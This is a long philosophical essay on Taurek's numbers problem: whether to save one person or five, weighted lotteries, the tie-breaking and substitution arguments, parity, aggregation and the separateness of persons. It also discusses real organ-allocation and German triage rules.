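One objection to the lottery is that if David wins, five people die whom you could have saved. Hirose raised the same objection in a case of one person against a million, where even a weighted lottery leaves some chance that the million will die. Saunders thought this was no objection, because the whole purpose of the lottery was to give the smaller group a chance.

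The strength of that reply depends on who gives it. Someone who agrees with Taurek that five deaths are not worse than one can deny that the lottery makes the expected outcome worse. Saunders also allowed for people who think that five deaths are worse. To defend the lottery, they have to explain why giving David a 1/6 chance justifies two-thirds of an additional expected death. If Henning is right, they cannot answer that the chance gives David part of what he needs, so they have to say that saving the five without a draw would wrong him, even though the rescuer considered his claim as one of six equal claims.

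Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers and equal chances both matter, so you should neither always save the larger group nor always toss a coin. Lawlor takes a similar approach when you can try to save either of two people but are more likely to succeed with one. Lang and Lawlor add that Taurek's own argument for the importance of equal chances should have led him to accept that both matter.

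Pluralism is attractive because it can weigh equal chances against the expected lives lost by tossing a coin. Tossing a coin between groups of 1,000 and 1,001 people, rather than saving the larger group, loses half an expected life and gives an even chance to 1,000 people who would otherwise have none. Tossing a coin between one person and a million loses almost 500,000 expected lives to give one person that chance. A pluralist can toss the coin in the first case and simply save the million in the second. The drug case is harder because giving David an even chance would lose two expected lives, and pluralists who agree that both lives saved and equal chances matter could disagree about whether that loss is too great.

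### If you are not sure that numbers count

In *Never Just Save the Few* (2022), Leora Sung addressed people who are almost convinced that you may save either David or the five. Saving the five is permissible whether or not they are right, but saving David is wrong if numbers do count. Saving the five is therefore the safe choice. Sung compared it to taking an umbrella that you may not need but that is so light you will not notice it.

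The same reasoning can seem far too demanding. Someone who thought there was a small chance that morality requires enormous sacrifices might have to enter a burning building and die to save two people. Sung replied that this person has a strong reason of her own to stay out, whereas the owner of the drug has no such reason to prefer David when all six patients are strangers.

Someone who suspects that fairness requires a coin toss is harder to answer. If it does, saving the five without one is wrong, so every choice is wrong on some view. Sung accepted this and argued only that you should never *just* save the few. You may save them only if some other principle favors it, such as a duty to follow the result of a fair lottery. If there is no time for a lottery, you should save the many. Otherwise, Sung suggested acting on whichever remaining principle you think is most likely to be true, and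 expected that most people would choose saving the larger group. A numbers skeptic can follow this advice without conceding that numbers count.

### What people choose

In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts on medical decisions to choose between two colon cancer screening tests. The budget would cover either a less effective test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, or a more effective test for half the population, which would save 1,100. Among the jurors, 56% chose the test for everyone, as did 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the decision experts. Most people who chose it gave fairness as their reason.

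Many people, then, will give up some lives for equal treatment. But the difference in lives saved was only a tenth, so the result does not suggest that they would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. They seem to have wanted everyone to receive something. A desire for equal chances alone would not explain their preference, because a lottery for the better test would have given everyone an equal chance of getting it. A follow-up, *Preference for Equity as a Framing Effect* (2001), supports this reading, since the preference weakened when neither test could reach the whole population.

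In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, website visitors from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Sparing more lives was one of their three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and younger people over older ones. Characters in the larger group were roughly 50 percentage points more likely to be spared than those in the smaller one. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they do not represent their countries. They had to choose one group or the other and could not ask for a coin toss or a lottery.

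The Moral Machine is good evidence that most people give weight to numbers, but it doesn't show whether they believe there is a duty to save the larger group. A visitor who agreed with Munoz-Dardé that you may save either group could still have spared the larger one every time. Even if nearly everyone believed in the duty, Taurek would have asked them for their reasons.

### Organs and intensive care beds

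Hospitals face choices like the drug case, and their rules often don't save as many lives as possible. In the United States, adults waiting for a liver get priority mainly according to how likely they are to die within three months without one, rather than how long they would live with it. A patient who needs both a heart and a liver can receive both from a single donor, even though two other patients might each have lived with one of the organs. The kidney system introduced in December 2014 directs the best fifth of kidneys toward the adults likely to live longest after a transplant, but it also gives considerable weight to time spent waiting. None of these rules is a lottery, and Taurek's reason for limiting the role of numbers is not concern for the sickest patients.

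Germany had a national rule for intensive care from December 2022, after people with severe disabilities complained to the Constitutional Court that the law did not protect them if beds ran out. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), when an infectious disease contributed to a shortage, doctors could consider only each patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and not age, disability or frailty as such. They could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another who was much more likely to survive. They also could not consider that one patient might need a bed for six weeks, in which three others could recover one after another. This is the same choice as in the drug case, except that the scarce resource is time in a bed instead of doses.

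In an order published in November 2025, the court declared Germany's rule void from the start because the federal government had no power to make it. The judges did not decide whether the rule's content was acceptable, and the legislature still has a duty to protect disabled patients. The states are now mainly responsible for new rules. The state health ministers had a common approach on their agenda in June 2026, according to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026).

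Germany's council of disability organizations, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, wants the states to restrict doctors further. It argues in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)* that if several patients each have a real prospect of surviving intensive care, doctors should not compare their probabilities, because prejudice about disability could distort the comparison. A patient with a 40% chance would then have as strong a claim to the last bed as one with an 80% chance. The council does not say how doctors should choose between them, but a lottery would be one way.

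## Breaking ties: counting people without adding up their losses

In the drug case, Kamm and Scanlon would save the five rather than hold a lottery or toss a coin, and they think they can justify this without claiming that five deaths add up to a greater loss than one. Many philosophers would like them to be right, because they agree with Taurek that nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses but are sure he was wrong about whom to save.

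Scanlon especially needs such an argument. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he defended contractualism, the theory that right and wrong depend on which principles people could reasonably reject. In his version, only individuals can object to a principle, each on their own behalf. A group cannot object that its members' small losses add up to a large one, so Scanlon cannot appeal to the combined loss of the five either.

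### The tie-breaking argument

Suppose Al, Bob and Cait will each die without your help. Kamm and Scanlon compare three situations.

1. Only Al is in danger. You must save him.
2. Al and Bob are in danger in different places, and you can reach only one of them. You may save either, because their claims are equally strong and balance each other.
3. Cait is in danger too, and she is with Bob. You can save Al alone, or Bob and Cait together.

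If you may still save either side once Cait is there, her arrival, unlike Bob's, has not changed what you have to do, although she has as much to lose as he does. Scanlon thinks Cait could reasonably reject any principle that gave you this choice, because you would be deciding as you would if she were absent. Her claim must at least be able to break the tie, and if it does, you have to save her and Bob.

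Al will then die without any chance of rescue. Scanlon denies that this is unfair to Al, because you gave Al's claim its full weight when you balanced it against Bob's. He rejects the proportional lottery for the same reason. He grants that the lottery lets Cait make a difference by improving her side's chances, but he sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" once you have taken everyone's claim fully into account.

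Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, denies that a numbers skeptic ignores Cait. Her presence means that you may save her, and that you must save her if you save Bob, just as you must save Bob if you save her. Doggett then adds a fourth person, Diane, to Bob and Cait's group. Kamm and Scanlon already hold that you must save that group, so Diane's presence affects only whom you must save once you go there. A skeptic can say the same about Cait.

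Kamm and Scanlon could reply that adding a person to one side need not always affect where the rescuers go, but must do so if the two sides were tied before. Muñoz thinks this is the most plausible way to read Kamm. If David is in the north and Elise is in the south with fifty others, Kamm would send the rescuers south, and would still do so if Elise were in the north with David. Elise cannot complain that her location made no difference, because the two sides were not tied without her.

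The narrower principle fits Kamm's judgments better, but it is much closer to the conclusion she wants. A skeptic accepts that Cait's claim is as strong as Bob's, and that you would have been free to go to her if she had been there without him. But the skeptic denies that the two of them together have a stronger claim on the boat than either would have alone. Doggett thinks that anyone who simply insists that Cait must break the tie is restating the duty to save the larger group without arguing for it.

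### Whether Cait's claim breaks the tie by itself

Scanlon's critics also argued that he had not really avoided aggregation. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, argued that because Al's claim is equal to Bob's and to Cait's, no comparison between two people favors going to Bob and Cait. That choice is favored only when you consider Cait's claim in combination with Bob's, which Otsuka called an appeal to "the claim of a group of individuals". Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, quotes the passage and agrees with it.

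Rahul Kumar defended Scanlon in *Contractualism on Saving the Many* (2001). He held that Bob wins because he is lucky enough to be where Cait is, not because his claim is combined with hers. Kumar thought that as long as all three claims are valid and equal, Al is not wronged by the other two happening to be together.

One way to develop this defense is to say that Al's claim and Bob's neutralize each other, which leaves only Cait's. You must save her, and since you can save Bob as well, you must save him too. Doggett finds this very odd, because when only Al and Bob are in danger, their claims balance but you still have to save one of them, so the claims cannot have disappeared. They would have to neutralize each other only after Cait arrived. Doggett asks how Cait's need for rescue could be part of the reason why Bob's no longer counts.

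Kumar's defenders could answer that balanced claims cancel only as reasons to go one way rather than the other. Al and Bob both still give you a reason to go somewhere, and Cait gives you the only remaining reason to choose a direction. This answers Doggett's complaint. But a skeptic will ask why Al's claim cannot balance both Bob's and Cait's. It is just as strong as Cait's, and comparing it with Bob's did not weaken it. Al's claim is used up only if each claim may balance at most one claim on the other side. Pairing people off in this way until someone is left over is also a way to find out which group is larger without counting.

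Otsuka therefore seems right that a person who lets claims count only one at a time cannot use this argument to require saving Bob and Cait. But his objection does not show that combining equal claims is a mistake. Someone can let two lives count for more than one in this way without having to let headaches add up until they outweigh a life. Brooks also points out that Kamm and Scanlon's position differs from a simple demand for the best outcome, because the rescuer's own claim counts too. If you might drown on the way, you may have no duty to set out for either boat.

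In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) took up Otsuka's criticism and examined what different philosophers mean by pairwise comparison. She matches each person with one person on the opposing side and lets anyone left unmatched help decide the outcome. Otsuka takes pairwise comparison to mean looking for the strongest individual claim, and no single claim is strongest. In a separate objection, Otsuka has argued that Scanlon's view, like the skeptic's, leads to a cycle of preferences.

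### Substituting one survivor for another

In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Kamm gave another argument, which compares outcomes instead of balancing claims. Iwao Hirose agreed with Otsuka that the tie-breaking argument implicitly combines claims, but he thought the one comparing outcomes did not. In 2001 he restated it with three outcomes. In the table, 1 means that a person lives and 0 means that the person dies.

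| Outcome | Al | Bob | Cait |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: you save only Al | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y: you save only Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z: you save Bob and Cait | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The argument has three premises:

- **The Pareto principle.** Z is better than Y, because it is better for Cait and no worse for Al or Bob.
- **Equal value.** X and Y are equally good, because they differ only in who survives.
- **Substitution of equals.** If two outcomes are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

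It follows that Z is better than X, so it is better to save Bob and Cait than to save Al. The last premise seems very obvious. For example, if Fred and Gina are equally tall and Helen is taller than Fred, then Helen is taller than Gina. None of this requires adding Cait's loss to Bob's and comparing the total with Al's.

Hirose concludes only that one outcome is better, so he needs a further premise to show that we have a duty to bring it about. According to Lee (2016), in *Against Hirose’s Argument for Saving the Greater Number*, Hirose accepts that it is right, at least other things being equal, to bring about the best outcome. Doggett could accept Hirose's whole argument for that conclusion but reject this further premise, since he thinks you may save the few even if saving more people is better.

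Brooks objects that Y may not be an option, because you can't save Bob alone if he and Cait are in the same boat. But you can judge how good an outcome would be even if you can't bring it about, and in the drug case you could give one patient a dose and pour the rest away.

Pouring the medicine away seems worse than an ordinary failure to save someone, and several philosophers have used this to defend Taurek. Weyma Lübbe argued in 2008 that saving only Bob is worse than saving only Al, because you let Cait die and waste medicine that could have saved her, whereas saving Al leaves none for her. If she is right, X and Y are not equally good.

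Muñoz (2022) gives three replies in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*. Suppose a hundred people each need a hundredth of your drug, and one other person needs all of it. You could save ninety-nine of the hundred and throw away the last dose, so that two people die, or you could save the one and let the hundred die. Lübbe would have to call the first outcome worse because it includes a pointless death. Muñoz finds that strange even without counting the dead. It also fits badly with Taurek, who asked for whom an outcome was worse, and the fact that you could have prevented Cait's death doesn't make it worse for her.

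Muñoz's last reply is the most damaging. In this example, either three people or two others could share the drug. You might save one of the three, two of the three, or one of the other two. Each choice wastes some of the drug and lets someone die needlessly, so the waste gives a skeptic no reason to rank one below another. A skeptic should then say that saving one of the other two is no better or worse than saving one of the three, or than saving two of the three. But saving two of the three is clearly better than saving only one of those same two people. So Kamm's problem returns, and Lübbe's answer to it no longer works.

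### On a par

Muñoz thinks Taurek should deny that one survivor can stand in for another. Suppose you like coffee and tea for different reasons, and neither is better. If they were exactly equal in value, the smallest improvement to the coffee would make it better than the tea. But a slightly nicer temperature would improve the coffee, and you may still not find it better than the tea. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such things "on a par". Neither is better, but they are not interchangeable, because each is good in its own way.

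A skeptic can say the same about saving Al and saving Bob. Neither is better, but each death is a loss to a different person. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, but it doesn't follow that it is better than saving Al, just as the warmer coffee need not be better than the tea.

Which premise the skeptic rejects depends on what "equally good" means. If it means that neither outcome is better, X and Y are equally good, but you cannot always substitute one for the other. If it means that the outcomes are interchangeable, you can always substitute one for the other, but the skeptic will deny that X and Y are equally good.

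Muñoz gives each outcome a separate score for each person and never adds the scores up. One outcome is better than another only if it has a higher score for somebody and a lower score for nobody. By this rule Z is better than Y, but neither X nor Z is better than the other, because Al does better in X while Bob and Cait do better in Z. Adding up each row of the table would give Z two points and X one, but Taurek refused to add people's scores this way.

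If some things are on a par, the Pareto principle also needs careful wording. Hedden shows that it should require the better option to be at least as good for everyone else, not merely "not worse", or it will lead to circular rankings. Kamm and Hirose used the looser wording, but their argument still works with the stricter one, because Al and Bob fare exactly the same in Y and Z.

Lee reaches a similar objection through a different argument. He first complains that Hirose uses two standards without explaining when each applies, since Hirose calls X and Y equally good while the Pareto principle by itself does not rank them. This complaint is weak. The Pareto principle applies only to cases in which someone gains and nobody loses, so the two standards do not conflict.

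Lee's other point, which is better, is that people find the Pareto principle attractive because it never requires one person to bear a loss for the sake of others. That protection depends on keeping track of who gains and who loses. If you let Al and Bob trade places before applying the principle, it no longer protects Al, who loses his life if we choose Z over X. Leximin, another rule Lee mentions, also favors saving two people without adding up losses. It compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then the next worst off, and so on. The worst-off person dies in both X and Z, but the second worst-off person dies only in X. But leximin also ignores who is in each position, so a skeptic who thinks that people are not interchangeable has the same reason to reject it.

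Parity makes Taurek's view coherent, but gives little reason to believe it. If you keep improving the coffee, it will eventually be better than the tea. But Taurek thought that saving a hundred people was no better than saving one other person, so on his view even ninety-nine extra survivors are not enough of an improvement. Kamm points out that two things on a par can both be worse than a third. Saving Ian's finger is on a par with saving Japa's, and saving Karl's life is better than either. Someone could likewise think that saving two lives is better than saving one, even if saving any one person is on a par with saving any other. Muñoz reports that Kamm and Parfit both deny that different people's lives are interchangeable, and both think that the numbers count.

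### Coming closer to an equal rescue

Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman tried a third approach in *The Numbers Problem* (2006). In their example, you command troops under heavy fire in two isolated outposts, one with one soldier and the other with five. You can get armor to only one outpost, and any soldier without armor will die. If you had enough for everyone, they argue, you would have to share it equally. Since you don't, you should come as close to an equal distribution as you can, and giving armor to five of the six soldiers is closer than giving it to one. They would not toss a coin, because you owe the soldiers armor, not a chance of getting it.

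Whether giving armor to five of six soldiers comes closer to equality than giving it to one depends on how you measure inequality. Larry Temkin's method adds up the differences between every pair of people. If one soldier has armor, he is better off than each of the other five, which makes five differences. If five have armor, each is better off than the one without it, which also makes five. If nobody has armor, there are no differences.

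The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, does favor the larger group. It runs from 0, for perfect equality, toward 1, and it is 5/6 if you save the one and 1/6 if you save the five. Both calculations start from the same five differences. The results differ because the Gini coefficient then divides by the total amount of armor handed out, which is five times as large when five soldiers get some. A skeptic could fairly suspect that dividing by this total is what makes the number of people saved count.

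Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman base their case on a duty to rescue people equally, rather than on a measure that Taurek would have to accept. Muñoz takes this to be a duty to spread goods as widely as possible. Someone can value people equally without believing in such a duty. For example, a person who cares only about total well-being counts everyone's well-being the same but does not mind how widely it is spread. Muñoz also thinks the duty could be too strong. If you could give a full share of something to ninety-nine people or half a share to a hundred, the duty seems to require the half shares.

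The argument is most convincing for someone in the commander's position, who owes protection to every soldier. Taurek had already set such people apart when he discussed the army doctor and the coast guard captain. The owner of a private drug supply does not owe anyone a share of it, and so has no duty to distribute it equally or to come as close to that as possible.

### Three voters

Parfit ended his reply to Taurek with the slogan "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek thought that a coin toss best expressed equal concern. Muñoz argues in *Each Counts for One* that equality supports neither view, and he explains why by comparing rescues with elections.

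Suppose Al, Bob and Cait are going on vacation together, either to the Alps or the beach. Under majority rule, the group prefers the option that more of them prefer. Under unanimity rule, the group prefers an option only if all three do, and otherwise the options are tied.

| Preferences | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Al wants the Alps, Bob wants the beach, and Cait doesn't mind | Tie | Tie |
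| Cait decides that she wants the beach | Beach | Tie |
| Al and Bob then trade preferences | Beach | Tie |

When Al and Bob trade preferences, the result stays the same under both rules. Voting theorists call this property anonymity, meaning that the result depends only on how many people hold each preference. A rule that sent the group wherever Al wanted would not be anonymous. Most people mean anonymity when they say that a voting rule treats everyone equally, and the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved the standard theorem about majority rule in 1952, also called this property "egalitarian".

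The rules differ when Cait makes up her mind. Majority rule is responsive, meaning that her vote breaks the tie. Under unanimity rule, Al can still veto the beach, so the result doesn't change. May showed in 1953 that a rule can be anonymous without being responsive. Requiring a two-thirds majority is another example. Everyone's vote has the same weight, but if three people want one option and two want the other, neither side has two-thirds, and that is still true if one of the three changes sides.

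If we treat each person in a rescue as voting to be saved, Parfit's view works like majority rule and Taurek's like unanimity rule. Kamm and Scanlon are asking for responsiveness when they say that Cait must be able to break the tie. Muñoz finds responsiveness plausible but does not see how it follows from treating people as equals. Majority rule gives people more power to break ties, while unanimity rule gives them more power to make ties, since anyone can turn a defeat into a tie by changing their vote. Muñoz asks why the power to break ties should matter more than the power to make them.

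A defender of Kamm can object that anonymity is too weak a test. A rule that always chose the Alps, whatever anybody wanted, would be anonymous but show no concern for anyone. Equal concern must mean that each person counts for something and that nobody counts for more than anybody else. But Taurek's view meets that condition too, because on his view you must save Cait if she is the only one in danger, and you may not save Bob and leave her behind when you could save both.

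The comparison also makes the skeptic's position look slightly better than it is. In many real votes, a veto protects a person from what the majority wants, because without agreement things stay as they are. But Al's veto means only that you have no duty to leave him, and you may still go to Bob and Cait. His equal share of this power may do nothing for him, like a losing lottery ticket.

### Muñoz's conjecture

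Muñoz ends by conjecturing that no convincing argument from neutral premises exists either for or against counting the numbers. A premise is neutral if Taurek and his critics would both feel pressure to accept it. Equality is not neutral in this sense, because the two sides agree that everyone counts equally but disagree about how to count them.

Philosophers have kept trying to justify saving the greater number without adding up losses, and the attempts that Muñoz discusses fit the pattern. Erik Zhang argued in 2024 that a theory can require you to save more people even if it allows only individuals to object. Muñoz replies that Zhang assumes that two deaths are worse than one, which Taurek denied. Henning has argued that an impartial rescuer who wants each person's vote to be able to decide the matter should defer to the majority. That may well be true, but the argument starts from the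 assumption that each person's vote should be able to decide the matter.

Muñoz mentions some possible exceptions, including Sung's argument from uncertainty in *Never Just Save the Few*. That argument is about what a hesitant skeptic should do while the question is open, and it does not answer the question. Muñoz also allows that a general proof ruling out parity in rational preferences would count against Taurek. It might also count against many of Taurek's critics, since most of them rely on similar gaps in their own rankings.

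The conjecture is believable, but it rests on a small number of failed arguments. Even if two people share no premise that would settle their dispute, one of them can have a much more plausible view. An opponent can resist any valid argument by rejecting one of its premises, so what matters is how much the opponent has to give up. To resist Kamm's argument from substitution, a skeptic only has to deny that Al and Bob are interchangeable, which Kamm and Parfit deny as well. But to defend Taurek's full view, the skeptic must also hold that no number of extra survivors on Bob's side could ever make it better to go there than to Al. Muñoz does not recommend believing this, and calls Taurek's view extreme, "bordering on incredible".

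### When the claims are not equal

The tie-breaking argument begins with two equally strong claims. In his 2009 paper, Doggett tests it with an earlier version of his Finger case. You can save either Fred's life or both George's life and Helga's finger, and death would be equally bad for both men. Kamm and Doggett agree that you may save Fred. On their view, Helga's claim does not break the tie, even though one of the men will die whatever you do and the loss of her finger is avoidable.

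Kamm says you would not be respecting Fred if you took away his chance to live for such a small gain. Doggett wonders why Helga isn't the one being disrespected. He also changes the case so that Helga will lose her legs, and it seems to him, at least at first sight, that you should save her and George. So a loss can break a tie between lives only if it is large enough. Doggett suspects that we can tell which losses are large enough only by first deciding whom we ought to save.

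Uncertainty makes this problem much harder. Arthur, the philanthropist in Curran's example, could save ten patients from almost certain death or reduce a small risk of death for 100 million citizens. If the strength of a claim depends on how much Arthur would improve a person's prospects, no citizen's claim comes close to balancing a patient's, so there is no tie for the other citizens to break, however many there are. But if it depends on what a person would lose in the catastrophe itself, everyone who would die has as much to lose as each patient. Pairing the patients with ten of those people would leave millions over, though only in an outcome that will probably never happen. Kamm and Scanlon's argument applies only after somebody has decided how strong each claim is, so Arthur can't use it to decide whether to measure the citizens' claims by the risk they face now or by the deaths they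 might suffer.

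## Adding lives up, and the objection that persons are separate

Someone who adds lives up can defend saving the five without a tie-breaking argument. David's death would be bad, and the death of each of the five would be just as bad, even if the other four died too. If all five die, five equally bad things happen instead of one, which is worse. Parfit made the same argument in terms of losses, saying that David would lose as much as any one of the five, but that the five together would lose more.

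Taurek could not block the argument by denying that different people's losses can be compared, because he compared different people's pains himself. Parfit noted that some economists officially do deny this. On their view, we cannot meaningfully say that a person who loses an arm has lost more than somebody else who loses a finger.

### How much addition the drug case requires

According to Muñoz, Kavka argued in *The numbers should count* (1979) that Taurek must give up either the Pareto principle or transitivity. Transitivity means that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. On Taurek's view, saving only Bob is as good as saving Al, and saving Al is as good as saving both Bob and Cait. By transitivity, saving only Bob would then be as good as saving him and Cait, which the Pareto principle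 rules out. This is close to Hirose's argument from substitution, and a skeptic can resist it in the same way, by holding that the survivors are on a par and not interchangeable.

Neither principle refers to a total. Muñoz points out that concern for individuals is enough to justify the Pareto principle. If you care about Cait and can save her as well as Bob without making anyone worse off, you will want to save her.

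In *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, the legal scholar Bruce Chapman identifies the further assumptions that would commit you to adding up everyone's well-being. In his example, option F gives Tom, Dick and Harriet 1, 3 and 3 units of well-being, a total of 7. Option G gives them 4, 1 and 1, a total of 6. Chapman changes the options one step at a time, in ways that should not affect which is better.

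| Step | Option F | Option G | Why the ranking stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 1 | |
| Tom and Harriet trade places in G | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 4 | It doesn't matter who is in which position |
| Harriet loses two units in both | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | Only the sizes of people's gains and losses matter |
| Dick and Harriet trade places in F | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 2 | It doesn't matter who is in which position |

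In the last row, Harriet is better off under F and nobody is worse off, so F is better by the Pareto principle. F must therefore have been better at the start. The same method works for any two options with different totals, so anyone who accepts every step has to prefer the larger total.

The drug case requires less than this. If you let David trade places with one of the five, you can apply the Pareto principle without taking the same amount from someone in both options. You would need that step, or something like it, to compare losses of different sizes and show that enough headaches are worse than a death, but not to show that five deaths are worse than one. So you can consistently count lives and refuse to add up headaches. Leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off people first, does both.

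### From deaths to expected deaths

To extend addition to risk, you multiply each possible number of deaths by its probability and add the results. This expected number of deaths equals the sum of everyone's individual chances of dying. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if one person were certain to die. Someone who ranks dangers by expected deaths will treat these two cases as equally bad.

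Adding up deaths commits you to that only if you also assume that a given increase in a person's risk of death is always equally bad, whoever the person is and whatever happens to everyone else. Raising someone's risk from 99% to 100% must then be as bad as raising someone's risk from zero to 1%. One person's certain death therefore amounts to 100 increases of one percentage point, and it makes no difference whether one person bears all of them or 100 people bear one each.

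One can reject this assumption and still add across people. Suppose the badness of a risk grows with the square of its probability, so that a certain death has a badness of 1 and a 1% risk of death has a badness of 0.0001. A 1% risk to each of a hundred people then has a combined badness of 0.01, and the single certain death is a hundred times worse. Sunstein rejects a different part of the assumption. He thinks the harm of losing 200 million people at once is out of proportion to their number, so for him the badness of one person's risk depends on who else would die.

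The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for both adding across people and multiplying by probability. As Hirose explains in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons* (2013), Harsanyi proved that if individual and social preferences both follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and social preferences also satisfy the Pareto principle, then social preferences must follow a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. But the proof assumes that each extra percentage point of risk lowers a person's prospects by the same amount, other things being equal, because this is part of expected utility theory. It will not persuade anyone who doubts that assumption. It also allows some people's utilities to have more weight than others', so the idea that everyone counts equally needs separate support.

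### Three versions of the objection

The objection that persons are separate began as a criticism of utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians apply to a whole society a method of choosing that suits one person. It can be sensible for one person to accept a burden now for a greater benefit later. The online article *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of going to the dentist, where the person who bears the burden also gets the benefit. When the benefit goes to somebody else, the person who bears the burden is not compensated. Rawls concluded that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously.

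Robert Nozick used a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to defend individual rights. He claimed that "there is no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice", only different people with their own lives (quoted in a guide to his work from Essential Scholars, 2022). Making one person bear a burden for the sake of others, he wrote, "uses him and benefits the others".

In *The Justification of Equality*, Thomas Nagel looked for a reason to give priority to people who are badly off. He thought moral concern comes from imagining yourself in other people's positions, one person at a time, and that their claims do not then "go into a big hopper with all the others". When claims conflict, he suggested comparing people in pairs and looking for the result that is least unacceptable to the person who would find it hardest to accept. His example is a parent with one happy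 child and one who has a painful handicap. Moving to the city would get the second child medical treatment, and moving to the suburbs would benefit the first child even more. Nagel thought helping the second child was more urgent, and would remain just as urgent if there were another happy child who would also prefer the suburbs.

Nagel's method does not favor either side in the drug case. David dies if you save the five, and each of the five dies if you save David, so the most unacceptable loss to any one person is the same either way. Nagel also doubted that any plausible theory could ignore numbers completely. He found it very difficult to believe that very poor people facing severe hardship should come before slightly better-off people facing less severe but still substantial hardship, no matter how many people are in the second group.

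Rawls, Nozick and Nagel made different objections. Someone who says that persons are separate may mean that nobody experiences the total of several people's losses, that gains to some people do not compensate others, or that it is wrong to treat people as parts of a larger whole.

### Nobody bears the total

Taurek refused to add lives partly because nobody loses five lives when five people die. That is true, but we can count people without supposing that anyone suffers the sum. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection about Nozick's book, calls the social entity a "silly idea" that nobody needs in order to weigh benefits to different people. Weighing them requires only the common belief that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm.

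Chapman distinguishes between reducing the number of people who suffer a loss and reducing the size of one person's loss. He accepts that Taurek may be right that a loss is no larger because more people suffer it, but he asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing.

Taurek would say that the other deaths do count, but that they do not add up to something worse than David's death. He needs an argument for this claim. It is not enough to point out that no single person suffers the combined loss, because his opponents agree.

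Chapman notes a feature of his own proof that might trouble Taurek. At the start of the table, Tom would be three units better off under G than under F. After he trades places with Harriet, he has nothing at stake. The steps account for how much is at stake overall, but not for whom. A skeptic therefore has a reason to object to letting people trade places, the same step a skeptic rejects in Hirose's argument.

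### Losses without compensation

Whether you save David or the five, the survival of those you save does not compensate those who die. The lack of compensation therefore cannot be a reason to refuse to save the five. It might seem to favor saving them, since fewer people would then suffer an uncompensated loss, but a skeptic will not accept an argument that counts those people.

Nagel criticized Rawls more generally, arguing that even if utilitarians arrived at their view by treating society like one person, that would not show that it is wrong to add up different people's gains and losses. Utilitarians could instead think that more of what is good is better than less. Nagel found this idea plausible enough that anyone who rejects it should offer a better one. He also thought that the possibility of making up for a person's losses with gains in the same life does not favor any particular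 view about how to distribute benefits among people.

Those who benefit can sometimes make up for part of the disadvantage in advance. Taurek imagined a rescue service that David and the five all help to pay for. It would be unfair to charge David if the service would always save the five and leave him, so Taurek suggested that the rescuers flip a coin. Parfit replied that it would be just as unfair to charge David if he stood to lose only his umbrella, yet nobody would flip a coin between an umbrella and five lives. Parfit thought the five should pay David's share. This removes the unfair charge, though it doesn't compensate David for dying.

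Parfit accepted that it is in a way unfair when someone's claim loses only because other people happen to need the same help. He called this a natural injustice and argued that a coin toss could only transfer it to someone else, because if the coin favors David, the five die through bad luck instead.

### People as parts of a whole

Nozick's complaint about using people is strongest when a plan depends on having a victim. Doctors who kill someone to make Foot's serum, for example, could not save the others without that person. In the drug case, the five would do just as well if David had never fallen ill, so you aren't using him when you give them the drug he needs. Someone can therefore accept everything Nozick said about using people, condemn the killing, and still think the drug should go to the five.

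You might also treat people as parts of a whole by regarding them as replaceable. In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2025) imagines a utilitarian who wants only to maximize total well-being and sees each person as a means to that. Choosing between two people's lives would mean no more to this utilitarian than choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks seeing people this way would be obscene, but he denies that adding lives up requires it. You can want each person to live for that person's own sake, and feel a different loss depending on who dies. If you have a separate and equally strong desire for each of the six patients to live, you will prefer that five of them live rather than one.

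Chappell contrasts this attitude with that of "Generic Jim", who wants only that the worst-off person be less badly off, and who stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off. Taurek is not much like Jim, who does seem to care about too few people. Taurek would save Cait as well as Bob whenever he could, even if saving her did nothing for whoever was worst off. Chappell's argument from separate desires is a stronger objection to Taurek. To resist it, Taurek would have to say that concern for David and concern for each of the five do not combine like ordinary desires, even when they are equally strong.

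Hirose went through several interpretations of the separateness of persons and concluded that none of them justifies rejecting aggregation. But he used the word "aggregation" broadly. One of his examples is a rule for judging how well two people are doing:

½(*w₁* + *w₂*) − ¼|*w₁* − *w₂*|

Here *w₁* and *w₂* are the two people's levels of well-being. The rule takes their average and subtracts a quarter of the difference between them. If one person has 10 units and the other has none, the result is 2.5. If they have 4 units each, the result is 4, so the rule ranks the equal distribution higher even though its total is smaller.

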